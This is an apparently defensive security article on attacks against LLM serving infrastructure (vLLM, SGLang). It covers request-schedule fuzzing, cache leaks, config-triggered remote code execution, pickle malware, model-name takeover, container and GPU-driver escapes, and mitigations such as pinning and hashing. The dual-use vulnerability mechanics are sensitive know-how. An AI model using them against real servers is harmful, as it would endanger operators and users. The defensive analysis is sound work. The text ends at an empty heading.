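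Size limits don't prevent every crash. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) describes how a one-pixel image could crash a server running Idefics3, another model that processes images. The code misread the image's dimensions, and the resulting error stopped the whole engine.

### GRIEF: valid requests that interfere with each other

All of these attacks need an unusual file, link or header, but GRIEF, a tool Zhao and colleagues used to test vLLM and SGLang, needs only valid requests. It is a fuzzer, a program that tries many varied inputs to find bugs. GRIEF varies a whole schedule of requests, whereas most fuzzers vary the content of one input at a time. The schedule sets when each request arrives, how long it is, which requests begin with the same text and when a client cancels. GRIEF keeps the schedules that put the server under pressure, for example by filling the KV cache, and varies those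 further.

When an answer changes unexpectedly, GRIEF replays the schedule to find the cause. The change may be harmless, because a tiny rounding difference can decide which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. GRIEF therefore finds the first word at which the two answers differ and compares the probabilities. It dismisses the case if the words were nearly tied and reports it if one had become clearly less likely.

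The eight-hour tests used a very small model on one H100. The paper, from May 2026, counts 15 potential vulnerabilities in its text but only 13 in its table:

| Kind of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or answers | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The paper doesn't account for the other two.

The most worrying case is the KV cache bug that seemed to corrupt one user's answer with a value from another user's request. Zhao and colleagues conclude that vLLM could give a request a cache block that still held someone else's data, so the model chose its next words partly based on that person's conversation.

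A test of the effect used school maths problems and a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-8B. Each problem ran ten times in each of three conditions: alone, next to a normal request, and next to a request designed to trigger the bug. In one problem, about how many baby outfits a woman has, the correct answer is 87. Next to the trigger request, the model left out the 24 outfits that came from a friend and answered 63 in all ten runs. The server reported no error, and the wrong answer was as fluent as the right one.

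The attacker couldn't choose what wrong answer the victim received. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the text of the trigger request with unrelated text, the victim's wrong answer was identical. They don't claim that an attacker could use the bug to read a chosen person's data.

It is now disputed whether this bug, CVE-2026-7141, is a leak at all. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) shows that the record was labelled "disputed" by 25 August. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) quotes an outside commentator who suspects ordinary rounding is the cause. Groups of requests of different sizes can use different GPU routines, which round differently. According to the record, a proposed patch didn't help.

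The experiment gives this explanation some support. Leftover data from different texts should cause different mistakes, but the mistake never changed. That fits rounding, which depends on the size of the requests and not on their content. The mistake was also a forgotten 24, not a value from someone else's request. But GRIEF's probability check should have caught simple rounding, the answers stayed correct next to a normal request, and developers confirmed all seven findings of this kind. The leak between users is therefore plausible but unproven. A good way to settle the matter would be to repeat the experiment with vLLM's VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT setting turned on, which makes results independent of the grouping.

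The evidence is stronger for a subtler leak, CVE-2025-46570. vLLM returns the first word sooner when a prompt reuses another prompt's cached blocks, so a user can guess the beginning of someone else's prompt, send the guess and time the response. vLLM's guide cites research in which this timing separated right guesses from wrong ones almost perfectly with as few as eight tokens. To prevent this, clients or the gateway can add a secret value to each request in the cache_salt field. vLLM then shares blocks only between requests with the same value. This reduces speed somewhat, and vLLM doesn't do it by default.

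In another experiment, one client slowed a vLLM server for eight others, who were using it normally, by repeatedly sending one kind of valid request, never more than one at a time. Before the attack, the eight clients typically waited 12.1 milliseconds for the first token of an answer. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of their requests received a first token, after a typical wait of 18.8 seconds. Then nothing more came through until the attack stopped, when the server recovered by itself.

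The paper reports a 1,361-fold delay. The two median waits imply a factor of about 1,550, so the published figure probably uses a different average. Either way, one client made the server useless to everyone else without crashing it or causing an error message.

The attacker's request caused the delay by creating extra CPU work in the engine core, where the scheduler runs. The operating system kept interrupting the engine core, and each interruption held up all users at once. The GPU was partly idle, so the delay didn't come from requests queuing for it. Zhao and colleagues withhold the exact settings, but they say the requests asked for multiple completions, so a low cap on completions per request would probably help.

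GRIEF crashed SGLang in about two minutes. The server was running LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt one model to different tasks. A burst of requests for different adapters, combined with a nearly full cache, left the scheduler with a wrong list of loaded adapters. SGLang handled each kind of request without trouble on its own, and it kept answering normally for a short time before it crashed, so an operator would have had difficulty finding the cause in the log.

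### What a reverse proxy can stop

A reverse proxy can easily filter requests by path, headers, size and sender, but it is much less able to detect a video file that will make a decoder malfunction.

| Problem | What a reverse proxy can do | Repaired in vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Paths open without a key | Block them | No, this is documented behaviour |
| Key check fooled by the Host header | Block it by rejecting malformed headers | 0.22.0 |
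| Code execution through a video | Limit who can send video | 0.14.1 |
| Bypasses of the list of allowed sites | Remove media links, if it reads the content of requests | 0.17.0 and 0.26.0 |
| Oversized audio uploads | Block them by size | 0.24.0 |
| Images that exhaust memory on Nemotron-VL servers | Limit who can send images | 0.25.0 |

A login at the proxy blocks people without an account, which helps a lot on an internal server, but it doesn't stop a malicious employee or an attacker with a stolen account. A flaw like the one in the video decoder still scores 8.8 under the CVSS formula when the attacker needs an ordinary account. The login helps even less on a public chatbot where anyone can register.

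Size limits at the proxy stop a huge upload, but not a short link to a huge file or a small image that expands when the server decodes it. Limits on the number of requests wouldn't reliably have stopped the slowdown that GRIEF found, since the attacker sent one request at a time.

An operator therefore needs the patches as well as the proxy. Version 0.26.0 or later contains every repair in the table.

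## How can loading a model run an attacker's code?

vLLM reads a model's files before it accepts any requests, so a gateway that rejects bad requests can't stop an attack contained in those files. An attacker who publishes a malicious model needs no access to the server. The operator only has to download the model and start vLLM with it.

### What a model repository contains

A model on Hugging Face is stored in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. The weights take up nearly all the space. The repository also holds the configuration, tokenizer, chat template and sometimes Python code. The main configuration file, config.json, names the model's design, and vLLM uses that name to choose the code that will run the model.

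Configuration files and chat templates can also be dangerous, although only the Python files look like programs. A configuration file can contain the names of functions, classes and even other repositories. If vLLM looks up such a name and runs whatever it finds, whoever wrote the file has chosen what runs on the server. All four of the vLLM flaws described below began with a name in a configuration file. A chat template is a short script in Jinja, a templating language. Whoever edits it can add hidden instructions to every conversation without running any Python.

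### Pickled weights and safetensors

PyTorch's older weight files, which often end in .bin or .pt, are usually ZIP archives. They contain the model's weights and a pickle with instructions for assembling them, so opening the file can run a command, just as reading a pickled message can.

A safetensors file contains no pickle. It consists of an index, which gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The file contains nothing for the program that reads it to execute, though a bug in that program could still cause trouble.

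Pickle is still fairly common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. The figure probably overstates the problem for vLLM operators, because some of these models do other work, such as recognising objects in pictures or forecasting the weather. A repository can also offer the same weights in both pickle and safetensors formats, in which case vLLM loads the safetensors version. An operator can set `--load-format` to `safetensors` so that vLLM doesn't fall back on pickle.

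Safetensors protects only the weights file. The same repository can still contain malicious Python, or a configuration file that points to some. The format also can't show whether someone has altered the weights, for example to make the model stop refusing harmful requests.

### trust_remote_code and auto_map

Developers often publish a new kind of model before vLLM or Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, can run it. They can include the missing Python code in the model's repository and add an entry called auto_map to config.json, which specifies the Python file and class Transformers should use for a given part of the model. The entry can also point to a file in a different repository. Transformers then downloads the file and imports it, and importing a Python file runs the code in it.

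The trust_remote_code setting is supposed to control whether vLLM runs code from a model's repository. Unless the operator turns it on, a model that needs its own code should fail to load with an error. The operator can then choose another model, wait until vLLM supports the model's design, or read the code and turn the setting on. Turning it on permits whatever code the repository contains at the time of download, which may differ from the code the operator read.

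### Four flaws that got around the restrictions

Between December 2025 and June 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed four flaws that let a configuration file start code without the operator's permission.

CVE-2025-66448 was a flaw in vLLM's code for reading the configuration of Nemotron Nano VL, an Nvidia model that accepts images. The part of the model that processes images has its own auto_map entry, and vLLM fetched and ran the code named there even when trust_remote_code was off, according to OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config*. An attacker could publish a harmless-looking repository whose configuration pointed to a malicious one, so someone who read every file in the first repository would have found no malicious code. The attack probably also worked on operators who didn't want Nvidia's model, since the attacker writes the configuration and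 can declare any model to be of this type. Version 0.11.1 fixed the flaw, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail*.

That repair covered one model's configuration, but vLLM also followed auto_map entries elsewhere. When it starts, it uses a registry to match the model's design with code that can run it. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) describes how the registry imported the code named in every auto_map entry, again without checking trust_remote_code. This flaw, CVE-2026-22807, wasn't tied to one family of models and also worked with files in a local folder. It affected versions from 0.10.1 until 0.14.0, so operators who had installed 0.11.1 to fix the Nemotron flaw were still vulnerable.

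In CVE-2026-4944, vLLM's code for Nemotron-VL and for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, turned on trust_remote_code when loading a component through Transformers, regardless of the operator's setting. The developers may have done this because the models' image components needed their own code. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) notes that the two earlier fixes did not prevent this because they protected other parts of the program. The suggested remedy was to use the operator's setting and show a clear error if the model needed remote code. Version 0.18.0 fixed the flaw.

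This flaw has two identifiers. The first, NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, dates from 26 March 2026. According to Lutra Security's *Hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in vllm-project/vllm Bypasses User Security Control* (2026), the bug-reporting platform huntr published the second, CVE-2026-4944, for the same two lines of code on 28 May. The description of CVE-2026-4944 mentions only version 0.14.1, although the flaw affected every version from 0.10.1 to 0.17.1. An operator running 0.16.0 who looked up only this identifier could easily have concluded that the server was safe.

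CVE-2026-41523 involved the way vLLM loads activation functions, not trust_remote_code. Some models that classify or compare texts name an activation function in their configuration. vLLM imports this small mathematical function by name and applies it to the model's result. vLLM's developers had seen the danger and allowed only names that begin with "torch.nn.modules.", where PyTorch keeps its standard building blocks.

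This check was an assertion, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false. Programmers mostly use assertions to catch their own mistakes during testing, and Python skips them in optimised mode (set with the option -O or the variable PYTHONOPTIMIZE). In that mode, Python skipped the check and vLLM would import anything the configuration named. According to the advisory, reprinted by Corgea, common code-checking tools warn against using assertions this way, and the web framework Django had already replaced its own.

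The attack worked only if the operator used optimised mode and loaded a cross-encoder, a type of model that scores pairs of texts. The attacker controlled only a name, and vLLM called whatever it found under that name, passing no arguments. To run their own code, an attacker would presumably have had to place a file where Python looks for modules, a step the advisory doesn't explain. This flaw therefore seems harder to exploit than the others. NVD lists it as fixed in version 0.22.0.

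| Flaw | Where vLLM ran the code | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | Configuration of one Nvidia model | 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | Registry of model designs | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-4944, also CVE-2026-27893 | Code for Nemotron-VL and Kimi K2.5 | 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-41523 | Loading of activation functions | 0.22.0 |

The flaws kept returning because vLLM's developers put the check in each piece of code that imports an object by name, instead of in the shared function that does the importing. About 20 places in vLLM call that function, and each new model brings new code whose author has to remember the check. The advisory suggests replacing the assertion with an ordinary condition, which fixes one of those places. A check inside the shared function would be safer, because a programmer could then bypass it only on purpose.

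CVE-2026-22807 and CVE-2026-4944 score 8.8 rather than 9.8 because the attack works only if somebody loads the model. The advisory for CVE-2025-66448 calls the flaw critical, and the damage is the same, but the ratings entered for it give a score of only 7.1 because whoever rated it assumed that the attacker needs an account and some favourable circumstances. An operator who sorts flaws by score alone would rank it well below the other two, although all three are very similar.

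For operators who can't update, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* recommends loading only trusted models and blocking access to untrusted Hugging Face repositories. Blocking access stops vLLM from fetching a second repository, but it wouldn't have helped against CVE-2026-22807 if the malicious Python was already in the downloaded folder. So it's worth searching a new model's files for auto_map entries and Python code before loading it.

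### How common malicious models are

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested 145,000 models uploaded to three public hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Their tool, ModelShield, loads a model on an isolated machine, gives it made-up input and records the resulting calls to the operating system. Reading a password file and then sending data of a similar size to another computer would count as an attack, but reading the file alone would not.

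They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600. A further scan of 224,164 models on Hugging Face up to 19 August found 105 more, or about one in 2,100.

Ali and Case classed only two of the 41 as real-world malware, and the later scan added two more. Many of the rest may be demonstrations by security researchers. Ali and Case tested their tool on an older collection of 84 supposedly malicious models, 16 of which only printed a message.

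One of the real attacks was disguised as a version of the language model Qwen2 and gave the attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. People or automated systems downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. Anyone who checked the file size would have known that something was wrong, because the weights file was about 10 kilobytes and the model it imitated would have needed some 300 megabytes.

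The true number of malicious models is probably somewhat higher than 41. Malicious code that waits for a certain date, needs a missing package or attacks only Windows does nothing during ModelShield's test. To estimate how much the tool misses, Ali and Case ran four other scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected everything the scanners flagged. They found eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had caught. Eight models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the three misses suggest that the tool's miss rate isn't negligible.

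### What scanners miss and what they flag by mistake

The other four scanners look for dangerous functions by reading the instructions in a model's files, without running the model. This is faster and safer but produces many false alarms. In the test on 10,000 models, they flagged 565, of which 557 were harmless.

Many of these alarms are hard to avoid because harmless models and attacks can use the same functions. For example, YOLO, a popular family of models that detect objects in pictures, needs getattr to load. This function fetches a named part of a Python object, and an attacker can use it to fetch a function that runs commands. A scanner that forbids getattr will therefore reject YOLO models, but allowing it may let an attack through.

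Hugging Face scans pickle files itself, partly with a tool called PickleScan, and shows the results to visitors. In the popular repositories that Qin and colleagues examined, it had labelled 5,840 files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files, most of which were YOLO models, and found nothing malicious. The "unsafe" label may well be more accurate for obscure models, where malware is more likely, but operators who see it on harmless, well-known models will probably learn to ignore it.

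Qin and colleagues also compared scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates in this table cover only the files that each scanner managed to read:

| Scanner | Files it could read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

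PickleScan's perfect score for malicious files excludes seven attack files that it couldn't open. Such attacks package the pickle in a way that PyTorch or another library can load but the scanner can't read. Ali and Case tried ten ways of packaging or disguising a pickle, and PickleScan detected three. Since the scanners are public, attackers can test a file against them before uploading it. An operator should treat any file that a scanner can't read as having failed the scan.

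Qin and colleagues' DITTO avoids the packaging problem by letting the real library unpack the file. It then works through the pickle's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, and a language model judges whether the result looks like an attack. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files, but with the small model GPT-4.1 nano it missed 24, mostly obvious demonstrations. Its developers also assembled the test files, including two attacks they invented, so DITTO may perform worse in other people's tests.

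The scanners did worse on the 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found. ModelScan caught 29% of them, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and a fourth tool, ModelAudit, 93%. This comparison favors ModelShield because the set contains only models it had detected. On the older collection, ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models but detected only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. Of those it missed, 23 did nothing harmful when they ran.

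Tests of the same scanner can give very different results. Ali and Case report that Fickling caught 2 of the 84 malicious files in the older collection, while Qin and colleagues found that it missed hardly any in almost the same set. In Ali and Case's test, Fickling couldn't open PyTorch's archives, which suggests that how people install and run a scanner can matter more than which one they choose. Before relying on a scanner, an operator should try it on a file that it ought to flag.

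Another approach is to restrict what a pickle can do while it loads. PyTorch has a reader that allows only a fixed list of functions, and a research tool called PickleBall generates a suitable list for each library. In tests, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models but also blocked 51 of the 252 harmless ones, including most of the YOLO models. Such a reader should cause fewer problems with language models, whose weights files usually contain only tables of numbers.

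None of this replaces checking the configuration. A tool that examines only pickle files won't detect a config.json that makes vLLM load code from another repository.

### When a stranger takes over a model's name

An operator can also choose a trustworthy model and later receive different files under the same name. vLLM requests a model from Hugging Face by its owner's name and the model's name, such as AI0rg/Translator_v1, an example from *Model Namespace Reuse* by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 found that when an owner deletes their account, anyone can register the owner's name again.

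An attacker looks for a deleted account whose models other people's programs still request, registers the account name, and uploads their own files to a repository with the old model's name. A server that already has a copy of the model may be unaffected. But many containers start without saved files and download the model each time, so a routine restart can download the attacker's version.

Renamed accounts carry a similar risk. SecurityWeek describes attackers who search for models whose owners have changed their account names. Hugging Face normally redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so an operator may never learn of the change. If an attacker manages to register the old name, requests for it can return the attacker's files instead.

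Unit 42 published this in September 2025, and Hugging Face may have made such takeovers harder since then. The underlying weakness is also on the operator's side, because automated systems often rely on the name rather than the current owner or commit, according to Anvilogic's *Namespace Recycling Leaves Thousands of AI Projects Vulnerable* (2025).

### Pinning a commit and checking a hash

Hugging Face stores models with Git, the usual system for tracking changes to software, as SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* mentions. A commit is a saved state of all the files in a repository. Git calculates a 40-character identifier for each commit from the files and their history, so different files produce a different identifier.

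An operator can tell vLLM to load one particular commit by giving the commit's full identifier in the --revision setting. If a stranger takes over the repository's name and uploads new files, the server won't load them. The download fails if the new repository lacks that commit, and it fetches the original files if the stranger copied the original history. The operator needs to give the full identifier because a branch name such as "main" means the latest version, and an owner can move a tag such as "v1.0" to other files.

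vLLM has separate settings for the version of the tokenizer and of the model's Python code, --tokenizer-revision and --code-revision, so an operator who has turned on trust_remote_code should check that all three are fixed. Even this wouldn't have stopped CVE-2025-66448. The faulty code passed along the name of the second repository but no commit, and so it would have fetched whatever was newest there.

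A hash identifies the exact contents of a single file, as the commit identifier does for a commit. The operator computes a hash for each file with a standard function such as SHA-256, and the result changes if even one bit of the file changes. Before every start, a script recalculates the hashes and compares them with the recorded ones. This also catches changes that happen on the operator's own storage after the download, and changes by someone who has broken into Hugging Face. The operator has to keep the recorded hashes separate from the files, since an attacker who can replace a file can usually replace a hash stored next to it.

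Pinning and hashing guarantee only that the files are the ones the operator reviewed. If those files were malicious, the server will still load them every time. Pinning also delays corrections to the model, such as a repaired chat template, until somebody reviews them and updates the identifier.

If the owner deletes the repository, a pinned download fails and the server may not start. An operator can avoid this by keeping the reviewed files in its own storage and loading the model from there. The server then no longer needs access to Hugging Face, so the operator can block that access with a firewall. This prevents a configuration file from making the server download code from another repository there.

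## What risks does the container image add?

An operator who has checked and pinned a model still runs it with several hundred packages from a container image. A flaw in any of them may give an attacker a way in. The container also limits how much of the machine an attacker can reach after a break-in.

### Layers and inherited flaws

Developers build an image from a recipe, usually a text file called a Dockerfile. The recipe names an existing image to start from (the base image) and lists steps such as installing a package or copying a file. Each step that changes files adds a layer, which records only those changes. When Docker starts a container, it stacks the layers and presents them to the programs inside as one ordinary file system.

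An image for GPU serving is typically built on one of Nvidia's CUDA images, which is itself built on a Linux distribution such as Ubuntu. Images that share a base also share its flaws. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) found one flaw in zlib, a compression library, in 23,013 of the images they scanned. About 1.13 million images built on top of those inherited a vulnerable layer. The true number is probably higher, since they had traced the layers of only 44% of Docker Hub's repositories, starting with the most popular.

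Security fixes are slow to reach a running server. After Ubuntu repairs a library, Nvidia has to rebuild its image, vLLM's developers have to rebuild theirs on top of it, and the operator has to download the result and restart the server. A developer who builds on someone else's image can shorten the wait by installing the repaired library in a new layer.

When a later build step replaces or deletes a file, the old copy stays in an earlier layer of the container image, hidden from running programs. A password that a developer copies into an image and removes in a later step therefore remains readable to anyone who downloads the image.

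GPU images are large mostly because of the libraries that do the calculations. Nvidia's libraries and PyTorch contain compiled code for several generations of GPU, and any one server uses only part of it. Some routines are compiled only when the server starts, so an image may also need a compiler. The weights usually aren't in the image.

### Tags and digests

Operators usually request an image by its name and a tag, a label such as "latest" or "v0.13.0". The publisher can move a tag to a different image at any time. Minimus, which sells hardened images, gives an example command without a tag for its vLLM build, so Docker uses "latest". Two machines that run this command a month apart may therefore get different software, even though the operator's records show the same command for both.

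A digest is a SHA-256 hash that identifies one exact image. Docker computes it from a short file that lists the hashes of the image's layers, so a change to any layer produces a different digest. An operator who requests an image by digest gets either that image or an error.

Pinning an image, like pinning a model, keeps out later fixes and doesn't help if the image was malicious from the start. The operator therefore needs a routine for testing newer images and updating the pinned digest.

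### A scan of one vLLM image

A vulnerability scanner lists the packages in an image and looks up their versions in databases of known flaws. SUSE's *vllm-openai:0.13.0-5.3* shows the result for one build of vLLM 0.13.0, an image of 5.7 gigabytes. SUSE, a Linux company, sells supported software, but this scan hardly flatters its product:

| Severity | Findings | With a fix available | In vLLM itself |
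|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Medium | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Low | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 53 | 52 | 6 |

The 53 findings concern only 22 packages. Chainguard's build of vLLM contains 617 packages, and SUSE's probably contains roughly as many, so the great majority had no known flaw. None of the findings is in PyTorch or Nvidia's libraries, which take up much of the space, so an image's size is a poor guide to how many known flaws it contains.

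The critical finding is presumably the video flaw that let an attacker run commands on the server, since version 0.14.1 fixed both. Two of the high-severity findings appear to be the flaws that let a model's configuration run code without permission, since they were fixed in the same versions, 0.14.0 and 0.18.0. An operator of this image should worry about these findings first.

It is harder to say how many of the other findings affect a running server. At least 28 of the 53 are in packages that vLLM can use while answering requests: the six in vLLM itself, 18 in the web library aiohttp, and one each in the packages that read images, handle uploads, split text into tokens and force answers into a set format. But vLLM uses aiohttp mainly to send web requests, for example to download media, so a flaw in aiohttp's code for receiving requests would matter little here. Some other packages have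 no obvious use on the server. One of the high-severity findings is in nbconvert, which converts Jupyter notebooks, which data scientists use for experiments.

Updating would remove nearly all of these findings. vLLM 0.19.0 fixes all six in vLLM, and one new version of aiohttp fixes all 18 in aiohttp, so these two updates would remove almost half the list. The only finding without a fix is in diskcache, a library that stores data on disk for reuse. Intel reports the same version of diskcache, with the flaw still unfixed, in its own vLLM 0.21.0 image.

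The list is also out of date. It contains no vLLM flaws fixed in versions after 0.19.0, so the scan probably dates from spring 2026. Several flaws that became public later also affect version 0.13.0, including the one that let attackers bypass the API key with a malformed Host header. A new scan of the same image would therefore find more flaws.

There is less evidence about the project's own image. *Critical security issues reported by Prisma regarding Python 3.8*, a post on vLLM's forum, describes a scan of the official image of version 0.10.0. Prisma, a commercial scanner, had reported critical flaws in Python 3.8, apparently in the image's 60th layer. A reply called this a likely false positive because the server runs on Python 3.12. A leftover copy of Python 3.8 that the server never uses would explain why the scanner found one version while the server runs on another. The official image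 of 0.13.0 must contain the same six flaws in vLLM as SUSE's, and probably many of the same Python packages. It should also have more findings in operating-system packages, because SUSE uses an unusually small base image. Only two of SUSE's 53 findings are in operating-system packages, both in the database library SQLite.

### How flawed are popular images in general?

These numbers can be compared with those for other software in an August 2026 study by Kapelinski and colleagues. They catalogued 12.7 million repositories on Docker Hub and ranked images by exposure, meaning an image's own downloads plus those of the images built on it. Alpine, a small Linux distribution, came first, with 11.8 billion downloads of its own and roughly 71 billion through other images. They then scanned the image with the latest tag from each of the 52,895 highest-ranked repositories, which account for 84.7%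 of all downloads.

Six tools examined every image. One listed its components, three looked for known flaws, one checked its configuration, and one searched for secrets such as passwords and keys.

| What the tools found | Share of images |
|---|---|
| At least one known flaw | 96.3% |
| At least one critical flaw | 93.4% |
| At least one apparent secret | 76.9% |
| At least one configuration problem | 98.0% |
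| No dedicated user, so the program runs as root | 79.1% |
| A possible password or key in a setting or file | 19.5% |

The typical image had 885 findings of known flaws, but this number counts a flaw once for each scanner that found it, up to three times. The scanners also disagreed a lot, and only 2.7% of the distinct flaws were found by all three. SUSE's 53 findings therefore can't be compared directly with the 885, though the gap is large enough that its image is probably better than most.

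The other two headline figures overstate the risk. Kapelinski and colleagues checked 1,100 of the apparent secrets by hand and judged only three to be plausible working credentials. Most of the rest were checksums and other harmless system data. Nearly all of the 98.0% comes from a single check, for a Docker feature that verifies an image's signature. An operator turns that feature on when downloading, so you can't infer much about the image from its absence. The figure for root is more useful because it describes how the program will run.

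The study combines its results for AI images with those for other images. Its sample very probably included vLLM's official image, since only about 15,000 repositories on Docker Hub have had a million downloads in total and vLLM's gets more than a million every month. The results for that image may well differ from the rest. Across the whole sample, 76.9% of the critical and high-severity findings were in operating-system packages, compared with none of the 21 in SUSE's vLLM image.

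An image's download count was almost unrelated to its number of flaws. Its age mattered more, as images updated within the past year had a median of 414 findings, compared with 1,085 for older ones.

### What a container isolates

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine they run on, called the host. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives them their own file system, process list and network addresses, but they share that kernel with every other program on the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, Sanoj and Nath, 2026) describes containers as the lighter option, which is much of the reason they are popular.

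An attacker who uses the video flaw to run commands inside vLLM's container can read whatever vLLM can. The container should keep them away from the host's other files and programs, but common ways of starting vLLM weaken this protection.

The first risk is that the container runs as root. Unless the operator configures Docker otherwise, root inside a container is the same user as root on the host. The kernel restricts some of root's privileges inside the container, but an attacker who escapes through a flaw will usually have full control of the machine. Minimus's hardened image runs as root "to support required functions", as does the public image. An operator can try to start the container as an ordinary user, or have the kernel treat root in the container as an ordinary user on the host.

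Minimus's command also lets the container write to a folder on the host, so that vLLM can store the model there and doesn't have to download it again after each restart. An attacker who takes over the server could therefore replace the model, and the change would survive even if the operator deleted the container and started a clean one. Once the model is in place, the operator can make the folder read-only.

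Shared memory is another weak point. vLLM's worker processes use it to exchange data, and Docker's default allowance is too small for that. Minimus solves this with --ipc=host, which gives the container access to the host's shared memory, where other programs may also keep data. Qualcomm's *LLM Workflows with vLLM* instead uses --shm-size to give the container two gigabytes of its own. A separate allocation is safer and should work just as well if it is large enough.

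But Qualcomm's command, unlike Minimus's, also turns on host networking. Normally, other machines can reach only the container ports that the operator publishes, such as port 8000 for the API. With host networking, every port that vLLM opens is opened directly on the host. The vulnerable internal sockets in vLLM and SGLang that listened on all interfaces would then have been open to the network even if the operator hadn't published them. The container can also reach services on the host that accept connections only from localhost. Operators who spread a model over several machines often use host networking because it is simpler, which makes the firewall described earlier even more important for them.

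### Why GPU access is a special case

An operator can avoid most of these settings, but a serving engine needs the GPU. To use it, a program in the container has to call Nvidia's driver, part of which runs inside the host's kernel. The security company Quarkslab found two bugs in the open-source version of that driver. Any ordinary local process could trigger them, and a demonstration attack could read and change the kernel's memory. An attacker with that access can generally escape the container, since the kernel enforces its isolation.

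Such bugs aren't rare. On 30 September 2026, Nvidia disclosed 98 flaws in its display driver for Windows and Linux, 63 of them high-severity, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Many servers probably ran an affected driver for weeks afterwards, because updating a driver usually means stopping the model.

Attackers have now used flaws of this kind. The South Korean provider NHN Cloud announced on 6 December 2026 that someone had broken into containers in its Gwangju region through flaws in Nvidia's GPU drivers and installed malware. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the company also found signs of outside communication on a compromised hypervisor. NHN hadn't disclosed which flaws the attackers used or confirmed that any personal data was stolen.

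Updating the driver doesn't protect against every attack. In August 2026, researchers presented GPUThor, a version of Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory cells by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that GPUThor got past the error correction on the A6000, a workstation card, and gained root on the host. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use a different kind of memory, so this result doesn't show that they are vulnerable.

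### Escapes through Nvidia's Container Toolkit

Docker relies on Nvidia's Container Toolkit to connect a container to a GPU. When the container starts, the toolkit adds the GPU and the necessary driver files to it. The toolkit needs root on the host to do this, while handling an image that a stranger may have made.

In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit with a severity score of 9.0. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the toolkit started a helper program on the host, and that this program inherited environment variables from the image. An image could set a variable that made the helper load code from the image, and that code then ran as root on the host.

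Starting the malicious image was enough to trigger the attack, so a firewall against incoming connections gave no protection. Someone who had broken into a running vLLM server couldn't have used this flaw directly, because the helper ran only when a container was being created. The danger was greatest for cloud companies that let customers start their own images on shared machines.

Version 1.17.8 fixed the flaw, which affected versions up to 1.17.7. Operators who couldn't update could turn the helper off. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks when the details came out, according to its assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*.

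The toolkit has had other serious flaws. In 2024, Wiz found CVE-2024-0132. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover* describes it as a race condition, in which an attacker could change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. Nvidia disclosed another flaw of this type, CVE-2026-24260, on 1 July 2026, according to *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. It affects versions up to 1.19.0 and has a severity score of 8.5. Nvidia mentions running code and gaining extra privileges but doesn't explicitly mention escaping the container, although the severity score is based on damage spreading beyond the toolkit.

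Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version and includes no workaround. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026) shows that Amazon's Linux distribution had a fix on 20 July, 19 days after the disclosure.

The toolkit and the kernel-mode part of the driver are installed on the host, so scanning the vLLM image won't reveal their flaws and updating the image won't fix them. An operator has to track and update both components separately.

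Wiz advises against relying on containers alone and recommends a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. A stronger barrier matters most when several teams or customers share a machine. If the machine runs only vLLM, an attacker who escapes the container gains less, though they may still find passwords there for other systems. Virtual machines have flaws too. *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (The Hacker News, November 2026) describes how researchers read 127 gigabytes of a host's memory from inside a virtual machine at the cloud provider DigitalOcean. That attack needed an AMD processor and a feature for running one virtual machine inside another. Still, an attacker who starts in a container inside a virtual machine normally has to get through two barriers.

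### What hardened images fix and what they leave

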